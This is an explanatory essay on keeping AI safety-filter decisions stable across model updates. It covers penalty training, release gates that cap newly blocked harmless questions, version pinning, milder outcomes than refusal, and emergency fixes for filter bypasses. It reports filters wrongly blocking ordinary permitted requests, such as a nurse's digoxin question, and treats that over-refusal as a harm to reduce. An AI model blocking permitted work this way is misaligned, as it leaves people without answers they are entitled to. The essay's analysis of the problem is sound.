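A provider can reduce the new mistakes that come with retraining by penalising the new classifier for moving away from the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, tested this on networks that recognise objects in photographs. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is

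(error on the correct label) + w × (distance between the old and new scores).

In their best setting, the weight w is 6 if the old classifier got the example right and 1 if it got it wrong.

| Update | Newly wrong, ordinary training | Newly wrong, with the penalty | Total error, ordinary training | Total error, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 6.44% | 2.35% | 30.29% | 30.47% |
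| Replaced by a larger network | 4.89% | 2.92% | 25.85% | 26.53% |

When the network stayed the same size, the penalty prevented about four new mistakes per 100 photographs and raised total mistakes by only 0.18 per 100. With the larger network, it prevented about two and raised the total by 0.68. The penalty's weight also needs to be chosen carefully, because when Yan and colleagues raised it to 21 for the examples that the old network got right, new mistakes rose to 6.94% and total error to 33.55%.

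Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, in both the old and the new version, reduced new mistakes to 1.70% without raising total error, but it takes about 16 times as much computing every time the system runs. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead averages the parameters of several new models into one. This reduced new mistakes as much as averaging the models' outputs did, and the merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one, although the provider still has to train several models.

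*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to language models. The researchers trained a small set of extra parameters to imitate the old model wherever the model in training was wrong, and the new model elsewhere. On one test of everyday reasoning, an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 turned 10.3% of answers from right to wrong, and the method cut this to 6.1%. When the new model was far better than the old one, the method usually removed only about 1–5% of the new mistakes.

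None of these studies tested a safety classifier. The method should suit routine updates, where the old filter is mostly right, but the provider needs correct labels to know which of its decisions are right. It would have suited the August rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules poorly, because the launch filter blocked almost everything in the field, often wrongly. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the new model may inherit the old one's biases, which in a filter could include a tendency to block one profession unfairly.

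Operators can also keep the old version running and send it the requests the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They found no warning sign that worked for every task and update.

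### Release gates

A release gate is a test that a new version must pass before users get it. Providers already have reason to limit how many harmful requests a new filter misses. For stability, the gate should also limit how many harmless requests the new version blocks that the old one answered. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) credits Xie and colleagues with stating the general idea mathematically in 2021, as a requirement that the share of cases an update newly gets wrong be zero or below a fixed limit.

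A limit on total errors wouldn't be enough, because it can miss large changes that cancel out. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two open models by asking each question ten times. It found no reliable change on 79% of questions for Llama and 72% for Qwen. On the rest, gains and losses mostly cancelled out, although the typical shift was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine for Qwen.

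A 1% cap on new blocks would have stopped the update in the invented change notice. The cap would allow 17 new blocks among the 1,760 previously answered questions, and the update caused 30, even though it cut total blocks by 100. About 12 of the 30 may be noise, so a cap of zero would be impractical, and the provider should rerun the 30 questions before it rejects the update.

If a version fails the gate, the provider can train several equally accurate versions and choose the one with the fewest new blocks. The provider should then test that version on different questions, since its low count on the first set may be due to chance. The gate should also apply to each subject separately.

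Small changes can still add up. If each monthly update blocks 1% of the questions a service still answers, and no later update unblocks them, the service could stop answering about 11% of its original questions within a year. The provider should therefore also compare each new version with one from a year earlier.

Pinterest's labelling system has a comparable check. Before launching a measurement, the company compares the model's labels with those of human experts and requires the differences to stay within set limits. Dobi and colleagues call repeating this check at every model update "non-negotiable", because models differ widely in how many violations they find. Changes to the instructions must also pass the check.

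Gates also delay improvements. While the provider works on the 30 new blocks, users still can't get answers to the 130 questions that the new filter would have allowed. The provider could reasonably approve an exception if someone has read the 30 questions and judged the harm to be small.

### Keeping users on one version

During a staged rollout, a provider can let each conversation finish on the filter version it started with and move each user to the new version only once. It can also move whole organisations together, so that colleagues get the same decisions. Very long conversations need a cutoff date, or some would stay on an old filter for months.

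Grouping people this way makes experiments less precise, because colleagues ask similar questions and so their data partly overlap. If every hospital has m users and the correlation between their results is r, the provider needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many users as it would without grouping. With 50 users per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, that is almost twice as many.

If business customers get a 30-day overlap to test an update, each could switch on any day during it, and those who did nothing would switch on the last day. The main drawback is maintenance. A provider that releases a new filter every two weeks has to support three or four versions at once and add every urgent fix to each. Releasing routine updates to business customers once a quarter would reduce this to two versions at most.

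### Softer outcomes for borderline requests

Some borderline requests will get different decisions on different days whatever the provider does. The provider can reduce the harm from this inconsistency by choosing a milder response than a block.

| Outcome | What the nurse gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A full answer from a weaker model | The answer may be worse |
| Partial answer | A general explanation without the sensitive details | The missing details may be the ones that matter |
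| Clarifying question | A chance to explain the task | It takes time, and the service can't verify the reply |
| Human review | A decision by a trained person | Delay, staff costs and loss of privacy |

A fallback is probably the best of these options for the digoxin question, because a weaker model can answer it well. It works less well for a specialist whose question only the strongest model can handle.

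*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI's safe-completions training leads GPT-5 to give partial answers. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a general one scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.45 and 0.60, so training favours the general answer. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.10.

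Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts than the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers were more helpful. If a model's response changes from one day to the next, a change from a detailed answer to a general one should do less harm than a change from an answer to a refusal, though the researchers did not test day-to-day stability.

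People also seem to mind partial answers less than flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate replies to requests with an assigned harmless or harmful motive. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. But these answers were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. A nurse might think such an answer is complete, which could be more dangerous than a block. The service should say what it has left out, even if users then like the answer less.

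A clarifying question is useful when a request lacks context. The user's reply can help the model give a more relevant answer, but it shouldn't be enough to obtain dangerous details, because anyone can claim to be a nurse.

Human review is hard to provide at scale. If a service with 10 million requests a day sends 0.1% of them to reviewers who spend two minutes on each, it needs about 333 reviewer hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. It would also need reviewers at night, when a nurse may be able to wait only minutes for an answer. Review is more realistic for repeated blocks at a verified organisation, where one decision can apply to hundreds of later requests.

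### When a danger appears

These measures slow changes down, so a provider also needs an emergency process for fixing serious weaknesses in its filter. For an urgent fix, the provider would skip the overlap period and delete any stored answers that the fix affects. It would also replace the full release gate with a short test on everyday requests, which could take an hour and would catch the worst mistakes.

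The full test and a dated notice should follow within a fixed time, such as two weeks. In the earlier example of a lowered threshold, the extra 5,000 blocks a day add up to 70,000 in two weeks and 1.8 million in a year, so a temporary fix that nobody reviews can do a lot of harm. Someone should decide by the deadline whether to keep, narrow or replace the fix. It shouldn't expire automatically, because that would reopen the weakness.

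Providers should put speed ahead of stability when the possible harm is severe, hard to reverse and likely to occur before a normal release. A bypass that gives people help with biological weapons meets that standard, but a cheaper classifier or a small gain in accuracy doesn't. A faulty update that blocks many harmless requests also needs a fast response, but the provider can usually restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with Codex, if that version is still safe.

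Providers should also accept less stable decisions when they release a much more capable model. Anthropic says Fable 5, for example, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Users who depend on steady decisions are better served if the provider keeps the older model available while it refines the new filter.

An emergency filter does less damage if it sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. The nurse then gets weaker answers for two weeks instead of no answers, and the weaker model offers little to the people the filter is meant to stop.
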